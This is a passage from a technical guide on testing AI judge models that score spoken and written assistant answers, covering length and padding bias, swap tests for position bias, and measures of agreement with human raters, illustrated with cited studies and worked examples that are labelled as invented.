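3. Have a person compare the versions and discard any pair in which the rewrite adds information, corrects a mistake or changes the formatting.
4. Grade every version in a separate request with the content prompt. For an audio judge, synthesise both versions in the same voice at the same speed.
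5. Subtract the score of the short version from the score of the padded one, and average the differences.

The rewriting prompt for this test has to rule out added explanation, because a fuller explanation could deserve a higher score on a content scale. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which studies the reward models that score answers during training, uses a prompt that asks for more explanation and context while keeping the same answer. That makes sense for mathematics problems, where the final answer is either right or wrong.

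Suppose the padded version scores one point higher for 14 of the 40 answers, the same for 22 and one point lower for 4. These numbers are invented. The average gain is

(14 − 4) / 40 = 0.25

with a standard error of 0.10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If a rival system's answers are two to three times as long and it leads by 0.25 on content, length alone could account for the lead. The same pairs also test the style judge, whose scores should fall.

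A judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass the padding test, so the team also needs control pairs. In each pair, one answer is a copy of the other with information the user needs removed, and its content score should be lower.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both kinds of test on written answers, with judges from 2024 and 2025. The padding set had 50 pairs, in which the answers averaged 64 words before expansion and 178 after. The control had 25 complete answers, each paired with a version cut to about 40% of its length. The padding columns below give the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

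| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, rubric and step-by-step reasoning | Prefers the complete answer to the cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but three also favoured padding under the plain prompt. Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but with 50 pairs the margin of error is up to 0.28 either way, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no preference. In 16 of the pairs, the model's "expansion" was shorter than the original, and Soumik counted whichever version was longer.

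Adding a rubric and asking for step-by-step reasoning made four of the five judges worse at ignoring padding. The rubric's criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward length. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a prompt can bring a judge closer to human readers while making it more likely to reward padding.

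Formatting had an even larger effect. Under the plain prompt, four of the judges preferred answers with markdown (the symbols that mark headings and lists) over plain prose with the same content, by 0.40 to 0.76. If the rewriting model adds bullet points along with the extra words, the padding test will measure the combined effect of length and formatting.

### Have newer judges solved the problem?

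*Reliability without Validity*, by contrast, found almost no preference for longer answers. It tested 21 text judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. No correlation reached 0.011. The paper suggests that length bias no longer needs special attention under standard comparison prompts, but warns that the result comes from a single prompt and may not hold for others.

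Three of its judges make this hard to accept. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have correlations of 0.0025 or less, but all three clearly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test. The correlation doesn't control for quality, so a preference for length could go unnoticed if the longer answers in the set were slightly worse. The values are also suspiciously small, since random variation alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons. One possible explanation is that the length differences partly cancelled out in the calculation because each judge saw every pair in both orders.

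For speech, the closest test of a 2026 judge is the one by Huo and colleagues described earlier. Speech judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred elaborate sentences to concise ones more strongly than listeners did, but the test used single sentences, not answers to questions. Lee and colleagues tested image judges for nine biases, but length was not one of them. No one appears to have repeated the tie test or the padding test on full spoken answers with judges from 2026.

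Broukhim and colleagues also collected ratings of the same 100 pairs from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash, and they have released their data. As a first attempt, a team could calculate how many points extra length is worth in these models' ratings and compare the result with the 3.52 points for human listeners.

### Holding length constant with a regression

A padding test measures the bias but doesn't correct the scores of real systems. To correct them, a developer can estimate how the score gap between two systems changes with the difference in the length of their answers, and then calculate the gap for answers of equal length. The numbers below are invented.

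| Question | Words in A's answer minus words in B's | A's content score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 1 |

A leads by 0.4 on average, and its answers are 20 words longer on average. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is found by multiplying each length difference's distance from its average by the matching score difference's distance from its average, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared length distances:

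slope = 100 / 4,000 = 0.025 points per word

The estimated gap at equal length is

0.4 − 0.025 × 20 = −0.1

so A's lead disappears. Five questions are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real estimate.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) applies the same idea to comparisons between text models. It fits a regression to the judge's preferences and removes the part it attributes to length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the adjusted results are harder to manipulate with verbose answers and match the Chatbot Arena ranking more closely.

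The method assumes that the whole effect of length is bias. If A's answers are longer because they include a step that B leaves out, the regression removes credit that A deserves. The method also assumes that each extra word has the same effect, although 20 more words may turn a 10-word fragment into an answer but add nothing to a 110-word answer. And if A is longer on every question, the estimate for equal lengths is an extrapolation, because no pair of answers had equal lengths.

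Including human content scores for the same answers in the regression helps with the first problem. The slope for length then shows how much the judge rewards extra words beyond what the human scores explain. The human raters should listen to the answers rather than read them. Some real quality will still be counted as bias, because a few ratings per answer measure quality only roughly.

Developers should apply this correction only to content scores. The style score is meant to take length into account, so removing the effect of length would give an overlong answer the same style score as one of suitable length.

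### Matching lengths and asking for brevity

A simpler method is to compare only answers of similar length, for example pairs within 10% of each other in word count. This needs no model of how length affects the score, but the remaining pairs have to be typical of the systems. If one assistant usually speaks 44 words and the other 113, the matching pairs will mostly be the first assistant's longest answers and the second's shortest. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, keeps all the pairs by matching the length of the reference answer to the answer under test. A voice team could instead ask both assistants for about 60 words, but it would then be testing how well they follow that instruction rather than how they normally speak.

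A separate conciseness score is also useful because judge models can apply a criterion about brevity when it is the only thing they have to grade. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) grades telephone-style agents on whether their replies are short enough to follow by ear, and marks down replies that give the caller too many details or questions at once. Judge models agreed closely with human linguists on the four qualities they grade in this benchmark, including conciseness, with kappa between 0.78 and 0.85.

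The conciseness score doesn't reduce the bias in the other scores, and averaging it with an inflated content score would bring back the cancellation described above. Bogavelli and colleagues avoid averaging because it can hide a serious failure on one measure. Instead, a conversation passes on user experience only if conciseness, progress and timing each reach a minimum. A voice team can copy this rule and report sentence complexity, as Zhao and colleagues do, alongside the word counts recommended earlier.

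The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the content prompt telling the judge to ignore length and give no credit for repetition. This works only if the judge can follow the instruction. Soumik's results are a reason for caution, although neither the rubric nor the reasoning prompt in that study was designed to make judges ignore length. Running the 40 padded pairs with and without the sentence takes 160 judge calls. If the padded answers still gain a quarter of a point when the sentence is included, the team needs one of the other corrections. The team should also run the control pairs with the new prompt, since a judge told to ignore length may stop penalizing answers that leave something out.

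## Testing for effects of presentation order

A judge has an order effect if it favours a response because of its position in the prompt. In a comparison, one response has to come first, and the judge may favour either the first or the second. A graded score involves only one response, but the order in which the prompt lists score levels, criteria and any worked examples can also affect the score.

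### The swap test

Zheng and colleagues used the standard check on MT-Bench in 2023:

1. Show the judge a pair of responses with A first and record the verdict.
2. Send the same pair in a new request with B first.
3. Translate "first" and "second" back into A and B.
4. Keep the verdict if both orders give the same winner. Otherwise, count the pair as a tie.

The ten pairs below are invented.

| Pair | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Result |
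|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | B | Tie (first position won twice) |
| 5 | A | A | A |
| 6 | A | B | Tie (first position won twice) |
| 7 | B | B | B |
| 8 | A | B | Tie (first position won twice) |
| 9 | B | A | Tie (second position won twice) |
| 10 | Tie | Tie | Tie |

The judge gives the same verdict in both orders for six of the ten pairs, a consistency rate of 60%. Of the other four pairs, it favours the first position in three and the second in one, so its net preference for the first position is (3 − 1)/10, or 20 percentage points.

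A wins 6 to 3 when it is always shown first, but B wins 5 to 4 when B is always shown first. Combining the two orders gives A a 3 to 2 lead with five ties, which is no evidence of a difference.

Ten pairs are too few to establish the direction of the bias, since four coin tosses split 3 to 1 or more unevenly five times in eight. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 10, which would be clear evidence of its direction.

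Some contradictions come from randomness in the judge's output, which a team can measure by sending each pair a third time in its original order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, tested both swapped and repeated orders. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap but on only 10.5% when the order stayed the same.

A test for order effects has to swap the order of the responses, because a judge can repeat its verdicts on reruns and still favor one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, but one position's share of wins was 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from an even split, respectively.

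### What swap tests found for speech

Manakul and colleagues ran the test on spoken versions of Chatbot Arena answers, which the judge compared on content. GPT-4o-Audio gave stable verdicts in 89.8% of pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 87.4% and Gemini-1.5-Flash in 76.6%. All three favoured the first answer, although the prompt included instructions to avoid position bias and to call ties sparingly. The instruction about ties may have led them to choose a winner between nearly equal answers.

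Judging sound was harder. When GPT-4o-Audio was asked which of two clips was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. Choosing the second clip both times is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the model scores 50% on these pairs, which helps explain its near-chance accuracy on speaking rate.

The figures from MTalk-Bench look much smaller. Du and colleagues subtracted the second position's share of wins from the first position's share.

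| Rater | First minus second, points |
|---|---|
| Human raters | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.7 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | −3.0 |

Only Gemini's lean is statistically distinguishable from zero. But these figures are net, so contradictions in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that picked whichever answer came first in 20% of pairs and whichever came second in another 15% would have a net lean of 5 points, close to Gemini's, but a consistency rate of only 65%. The table therefore doesn't show that these judges are more stable than those in AudioJudge.

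Presentation order still affects newer audio judges. Huo and colleagues had judges compare emotional and neutral readings of the same sentence, and scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Moving a clip to the other position changed its score by an average of 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a judge for speech does not reliably prevent this, since the average change was 0.80 for UniSRM and 0.10 for SQ-LLM.

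SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare the naturalness of speech, favoured the second clip in three studies. Huo and colleagues found that it chose the second clip in 91.6% of its decisive comparisons between concise and elaborate sentences. When Jeon and colleagues tested it on delivery, its accuracy was 29.4 points higher when the correct clip came second. It gave the second clip nearly one extra point on average in *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* (2026).

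The position a judge favours can change with the task, however. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4-mini compare written texts. When it judged which school text was easier to read, 97% of its contradictory verdicts favoured the first position, but when it judged student essays, 97% favoured the second. A team therefore has to run the swap test on its own material, with the prompt it plans to use.

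No one appears to have published consistency rates for judges from 2026 on the content of full spoken answers. For written answers, *Reliability without Validity* found that one position's share of wins was 0.4 percentage points from an even split for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

### Why close pairs flip more often

Suppose a judge gives a small bonus, b, to whichever response comes first, and d is how much better A seems to it than B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A wins is

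1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)) with A first, and 1 / (1 + e^−(d − b)) with A second.

With b = 0.5, the same bonus has very different effects:

| Quality gap, d | A wins when first | A wins when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The position bonus decides the winner when the responses are equally good, but rarely changes it when one is much better. Manakul and colleagues found this pattern in English recordings with known human ratings, where GPT-4o-Audio's choice depended on position more often when the ratings were closer. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart.

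Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs have little effect on a ranking, because either result is plausible. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of the readability pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated with the human one at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the judges and tasks they tested, only consistency on the pairs furthest apart clearly predicted a good ranking.

This is reassuring for a benchmark that includes both strong and weak systems, but less so for a team comparing two versions of one assistant, because most of the team's pairs are close and its decision depends on them.

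### Joined and separate clips

The July 2026 audit by Park and colleagues also tested whether order effects depend on how the judge receives the clips. The researchers either joined the two clips into one recording with a tone between them or attached them separately. They report results with separate clips for only two judges. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position twice.

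| Judge | Clean or noisy | Angry or neutral | More natural | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Joined clips* | | | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5% | 17% | 42% | 17% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 97% | 36% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 38% | 27% | 55% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 100% | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Voxtral-Small | 60% | 47% | 87% | 80% |
| *Separate clips* | | | | |
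| Gemini-3-Flash | 20% | 21% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 61% | 37% | 42% | 100% |

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time, so its verdicts contain no information about the clips. Audio-Flamingo-3 did the same on two tasks but was the most consistent judge at telling angry from neutral speech. A judge that passes the swap test on one property of the sound may therefore fail it on another.

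Separating the clips made GPT-Audio-1.5 more consistent on noise and naturalness, but not more accurate. It chose the clean clip only 39% of the time and the more natural one 49% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that the format matters for one judge, but their table also shows Gemini-3-Flash going from 17% to 100% on the speaker task. That task adds a third clip for reference, and both judges reached 100% with separate clips, so the prompt may not have made clear which clip was which when they weren't separated.

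The audit did not vary the quality gap within a task, but the naturalness pairs are still informative because listeners had rated the two clips at least one point apart on a five-point scale. Gemini-3-Flash chose the same position in 42% of these pairs, compared with 5% when one clip was noisy. A gap that is obvious to people may be small for the judge, and the bonus in the formula above is weighed against the gap as the judge measures it.

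Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct chose the clean clip in only 26% of its verdicts. In 38% of pairs, it chose the same position in both orders and so was right once, which accounts for 19 of those 26 points. It therefore chose the clean clip twice in 7% of pairs and the noisy clip twice in 55%. A team can catch this by including some pairs with a known answer in the swap test.

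### What swapping costs

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and an audio judge has to process every recording twice. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), which uses Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, avoids this by showing each pair once in random order, so neither system benefits from its position over many questions. But single verdicts may still depend on the order, and the team can't tell how many do. A sensible compromise is to randomise the order for the full test and judge a sample of 100 pairs in both orders.

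The tie rule can also remove much of the data. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares written answers containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after 31.4% of swaps on average. In *WARP* (2026), a study of generated text about public opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of comparisons. If 40% of 200 pairs become ties, 120 remain, and the margin of error for the win rate among them rises from seven points to nine. The remaining pairs are also mostly those with a large difference, so a small but consistent advantage may go undetected.

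A tie produced by the rule doesn't mean the judge found the answers equal. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that in about 75% of tied pairs of search results, the judge was more than 95% confident in both of its contradictory verdicts. Judges also seldom recognise real ties. Jeon and colleagues found that when two recordings matched a requested speaking style equally well or equally badly, GPT-4o Audio called a tie in 3.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 18.0%.

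Soumik found that swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs with one clearly better answer, swapping lowered every judge's accuracy on the misleading examples by 3 to 13 points. Soumik attributes the drop to the rule discarding correct verdicts. But some of the lost accuracy was probably luck, because a judge that contradicts itself is right in exactly one of the two orders, so a single order would get about half of those pairs right by chance.

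Softer rules keep more of the data. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes one that keeps the winner if one order gives a winner and the other a tie. A team can also average the judge's probabilities from the two orders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that this made the results more robust but not more accurate. With any rule, a team should report contradictions separately from ties. In the invented example, it would report three wins for A, two for B, one tie and four undecided pairs. People can listen to the undecided pairs if the choice between the systems depends on them.

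### Order inside a rubric

For graded scores, the best recent evidence comes from *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, which tested six open-weight judges on written text. The researchers rotated the five score levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the one in the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

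When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Asking for content before style could therefore give different scores from asking for style first. Scoring content and style in separate prompts, as recommended earlier, avoids this.

The researchers also compared scores from a fixed order of score levels with scores averaged over ten orders. The highest-scoring of four answers changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures probably overstate the order bias, because whole-number scores often tie and averaging breaks the ties. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no order bias, the top answer changed for 21% to 38% of prompts.

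Telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. A team that already grades each response three times can therefore shuffle the levels between runs without adding runs, though the gain is largest for strongly biased judges.

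The study did not include proprietary models or spoken answers, and no one appears to have tested whether the order of worked examples changes the scores of spoken answers. A team can check its own judge by grading 50 responses with the levels listed from 1 to 5 and again from 5 to 1, then comparing the difference in scores with the difference between two runs that use the same order.

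## Measuring agreement with human raters

A judge can ignore padding, give the same verdict in either order and repeat its scores exactly, yet still prefer answers that people dislike. To rule this out, a team needs human ratings of the same responses. A validation study has five steps:

1. Choose responses of varying quality from several systems.
2. Have at least three people rate each response with the judge's own rubric, one scale at a time.
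3. Measure how well the people agree with one another on each scale.
4. Run the judge on the same responses and measure its agreement with the people, separately for content, style and delivery.
5. If the judge will rank systems, compare the system averages as well.

The team should finalize the judge's prompt before step 4. If the team revises the prompt after seeing where the judge and the human raters disagree, it needs new responses for the final measurement.

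### Choosing the responses

If nearly every response is good, a study can't show whether the judge would detect a bad one. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares an audio judge with three human raters on 209 sessions. For speech clarity, 185 sessions had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5, and within that group the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.04. For accent handling, 203 sessions had an average human rating that high.

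The correlations were also low for sessions with middling human ratings, for example −0.05 for the naturalness of speech rhythm and intonation. But grouping sessions by these ratings leaves little variation within each group, so the correlations don't show whether the judge can distinguish good sessions from bad ones.

A team can avoid the problem by grading a large batch with the judge, then drawing half the sample at random and half in equal numbers from each score level. It should report the two halves separately, because the random half shows how the judge does on everyday traffic and the balanced half shows whether the judge can find failures.

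### What the raters hear

Human raters should listen to the responses even when the judge reads transcripts, because users will listen to them. If the voice garbles a word and the transcript doesn't show it, the resulting disagreement between the raters and the judge reflects a real error in the evaluation. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, the judges read each model's own text while the human experts listened with subtitles. In the few conversations where a model's speech differed from its text, the judges and the experts rated different things.

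The raters shouldn't know which system produced a response or how the judge rated it. They should also hear the responses in random order, because order affects people's judgments too. In *S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 22 people compared spoken answers from six systems. When the researchers swapped the order of 22 pairs, the preference changed in five, and in most of those the later answer had the advantage.

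Some ratings will be unusable. Du and colleagues discarded 26% of the human assessments they collected against their yes/no criteria.

### Do the people agree with one another?

Agreement between human raters should be measured first, because a judge can't match a standard that people don't share. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a study of simulated patients for medical training, reports low agreement. Two people rated each of 12 dialogues from 1 to 5 on naturalness, fluency and coherence, and their intraclass correlations were 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04, respectively. A value near 0 means that two ratings of the same dialogue are no more alike than ratings of different dialogues.

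The judge's coherence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human score, but this is weak evidence that the judge scores coherence well. The human raters hardly agreed with each other on coherence, Spearman's correlation was only 0.45, and with 12 dialogues one or two extreme scores can produce a high Pearson correlation.

Raters sometimes find fluency easier to agree on. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three people rated 30 written responses. Their agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for fluency and 0.65 for coverage of the user's interests. When agreement is low, the team should first discuss the most disputed responses and rewrite any scale level that raters interpreted differently. If the raters still differ because of taste, more raters per response will help.

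The number of raters also limits how well a judge can appear to do. Suppose two people's scores correlate at r, and an ideal judge gives exactly the score that a very large group would give on average. That judge's expected correlation with the average of k people is

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.4, the limit is 0.63 for one rater, 0.82 for the average of three and 0.93 for the average of ten. A judge that reaches 0.6 is therefore close to the limit when compared with one rater, but well below it when compared with the average of ten.

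For the same reason, a judge's agreement with a majority shouldn't be compared with the agreement between two individuals. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Claude Opus 5 agreed with a majority in 89.3% of cases, while individual experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88%. A fairer test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how closely that expert and the judge each agree with the remaining experts.

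### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa can show whether a judge's 4 means the same as a person's 4, which a correlation can't. It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement by chance)

The usual version squares each difference, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The chance value is the average squared difference when every judge score is paired with every human score, including scores for different responses. Some researchers use the absolute difference instead, which gives a different result, so a report should state which weights it used.

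The scores below are invented.

| Rater | Scores for ten responses | Exact matches | Pearson's r | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | | | |
| Judge A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Judge B | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Judge C | 3 every time | 3 | Undefined | 0 |

Judge A always scores one point above the human raters, so its average squared difference from them is 1. The average expected by chance is 3.1, so κ_w = 1 − 1/3.1 = 0.68. Judge C matches the human raters three times out of ten, but its κ_w is 0 because it would agree with them just as well if the responses were shuffled.

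Weighted kappa is the better choice when the exact score matters, for example when a team sends every answer below 3 for repair or uses a judge to continue a series of human grades. A correlation is enough when only the order matters, or when the team will later correct the judge's scores for being too high or too low overall. For yes/no criteria, unweighted kappa serves the same purpose as weighted kappa.

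Kappa becomes hard to interpret when almost all responses get the same score. *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of chatbots for emotional support, compares judge and human scores for two versions of a system. For one version, 70% of the scores matched exactly and weighted kappa was 0.57. For the other, 86.7% matched but kappa was only 0.19, because people gave nearly everything high marks and chance would have produced most of the matches.

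*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studies persuasion in voice conversations, reports kappas that were zero or undefined for behaviours present in almost every conversation. For these behaviours, the paper relies on the percentage of matches instead. That percentage is worth reporting, but it mostly shows that the judge can assign the common label. The remedy is to add more conversations in which the behaviour is absent.

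### Eleven systems, with and without the weakest two

The results of Du and colleagues show how much a system-level correlation depends on which systems are included. The next table ranks the 11 entries in MTalk-Bench, including the recorded human answers, by the share of yes/no criteria they met, first according to human raters and then according to GPT-4o Realtime, used as an audio judge in 2025.

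| Entry | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 77.38 | 77.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubao | 73.69 | 72.06 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Step-Audio-Chat | 71.86 | 69.01 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 71.82 | 67.34 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 70.81 | 72.35 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla | 68.70 | 71.94 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded human answers | 62.97 | 66.96 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
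| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 55.74 | 66.75 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 55.17 | 70.66 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Moshi | 37.26 | 43.76 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| AnyGPT | 32.76 | 55.05 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 52, so Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 52 / (11 × 120) = 1 − 312/1,320 = 0.76

Without Moshi and AnyGPT, the other nine keep their ranks, and the sum falls only to 50:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 50 / (9 × 80) = 1 − 300/720 = 0.58

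Removing the two weakest entries barely changes the judge's total error, but the correlation drops because the ranking task becomes harder. The sum of squared rank differences expected from random ordering falls from 220 for 11 entries to 120 for nine, while the judge's sum falls by only 2. Pearson's correlation falls further than Spearman's, from 0.87 to 0.57. Among the six entries that people ranked highest, Spearman's correlation is only 0.37.

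The 0.76 is somewhat reassuring for a team that wants to screen out broken systems, but the lower figures are more relevant to a team choosing between good ones. All of these figures are rough. The 95% interval for 0.76, based on 11 entries, runs from about 0.3 to 0.93, and the interval for 0.58, based on nine, includes zero.

Some of the mismatch comes from the human ranking. Step-Audio-Chat, Qwen-Omni-Turbo and GLM-4-Voice account for 27 of the 52, yet their human scores are only about one point apart. Each entry has about 145 human assessments. If the scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap between two entries has a standard error of about three points, so another group of raters could easily have reversed the order of those three.

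People scored Kimi-Audio more than 13 points below VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla, but the judge scored the two almost equally. The problem lies in the dialogues about vocal cues, where people gave Kimi-Audio 50.1, the ninth-best score, and the judge gave it 75.6, the second-best. Spearman's correlation between the judge and people, calculated from the published scores of all 11 entries, is 0.96 for meaning but 0.37 for vocal cues, so the overall figure of 0.76 overstates how well the judge agreed with people on vocal cues.

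### How weak verdicts can give a good ranking

Manakul and colleagues compared how two audio judges and human raters ranked whole systems. On the spoken version of Chatbot Arena, the judges compared content alone. SpeakBench has 13 systems and 508 human judgments, which cover content, delivery and sound quality together. For SpeakBench, the researchers also ran each judge with the three prompts described earlier and took a majority vote.

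| Test set | Judge | One judge | Three judges voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Chatbot Arena | GPT-4o-Audio | 0.902 | – |
| Spoken Chatbot Arena | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.805 | – |
| SpeakBench | GPT-4o-Audio | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| SpeakBench | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.846 | 0.912 |

Voting helped both judges, but 13 systems are too few to show how large the gain is. As Gemini rose from 0.846 to 0.912, the sum of squared rank differences fell from 56 to 32. A single system moving from five places away from its human ranking to one place away would account for the whole change. When the researchers added worked examples to the three prompts and joined the clips into one recording, GPT-4o-Audio rose again, to 0.846, but Gemini dropped back to 0.857.

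These rankings look far better than the single verdicts behind them. With a different prompt, an audio judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash matched only 51.4% of the original SpeakBench labels in the TRACE study. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 70% of questions, and the judge agrees with people on 65% of questions, with errors spread evenly. The judge then picks X on

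0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56%

of questions. Over 200 questions, X wins about 112 to 88, and the judge would put X first about 95 times out of 100. If people preferred X on only 55% of questions, the judge would pick it on 51.5% and would get the order right only about two times in three.

This depends on the errors being spread evenly. If the judge made all its errors on questions where people preferred X, perhaps because it favors Y's longer answers, it would pick X on only 70 − 35 = 35% of questions. It would still agree with people 65% of the time, but it would rank Y above X.

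*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (October 2026) found a similar contrast among people. Raters chose the better of two written descriptions of how someone speaks. Their agreement was weak (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35), partly because the sample was chosen to include many near-ties. Yet a ranking of 14 systems based on the human votes correlated at 0.895 with the ranking by a panel of judge models. The judges also matched the human majority more often when their own scores for the two descriptions were further apart, so a team can send people only the pairs that the judges score closely.

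### The early failure in S2S-Arena

In March 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that audio models were not ready to judge speech. They converted the judging instructions to speech and gave two models both the spoken instructions and the test sample.

| | Agreement with people | Agreement with itself on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime (October 2024 version) | 30.2% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 25.6% | 48.1% |
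| Two people | 83.7% | – |

The human raters had to pick a winner, so random guessing would have matched them about half the time. Both judges matched them less often than that. The agreement percentages are consistent with 43 comparisons, and 13 matches out of 43 is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge may have preferred the worse answers, or it may have often declared a tie or given no usable verdict.

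The result therefore shows that this set-up failed, not that audio models of the time couldn't judge speech. Giving the instructions aloud made the task harder, and later studies mostly gave them as text. Du and colleagues, who include three of the S2S-Arena researchers, obtained the far better system rankings described above only months later. But those rankings use averages over many answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

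### Does LLaMA-Omni's human check validate its scores?

In the human evaluation mentioned earlier, Fang and colleagues had five participants compare LLaMA-Omni with the SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio chains on 20 instructions per pairing. Each pairing received 100 votes on helpfulness and 100 on naturalness, and LLaMA-Omni led on both criteria in both pairings.

The human votes agree with the direction of the judge's scores but do little to validate them. There were only two pairings, so a judge guessing at random would pick both winners one time in four. No person graded the answers from 1 to 5, so it is unknown whether a judge's 3.5 matches a person's 3.5, or whether the judge can tell which answers are bad. The naturalness votes were about how the speech sounded, and GPT-4o had no access to the audio.

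The human check also put the chains at a disadvantage. All the systems were streaming with delays of 347 to 420 milliseconds, and at such short delays the chains' speech had frequent gaps and more errors. The judge's main results are for answers synthesised whole, which the participants never compared. In those results, LLaMA-Omni led SALMONN by only 0.07 points.

A real validation would have taken no more work. The participants made 400 judgments. If the same five people had each graded the same 60 answers, 20 from each system, with the judge's own prompt, they would have made 300 judgments. The researchers could then have measured how well the people agreed with each other and with GPT-4o, and whether GPT-4o scored consistently higher or lower than they did.

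### Who has tested the style score?

It is hard to find a 2026 study that measures human agreement on the style score itself, which rates whether the wording suits speech. *S³-Bench* (2026) comes closest. Its judge infers from the wording of a voice assistant's replies what academic level they are aimed at. Four people did the same for 400 dialogues and matched the judge in 79% to 83% of cases. At least 90% of the disagreements were by a single level.

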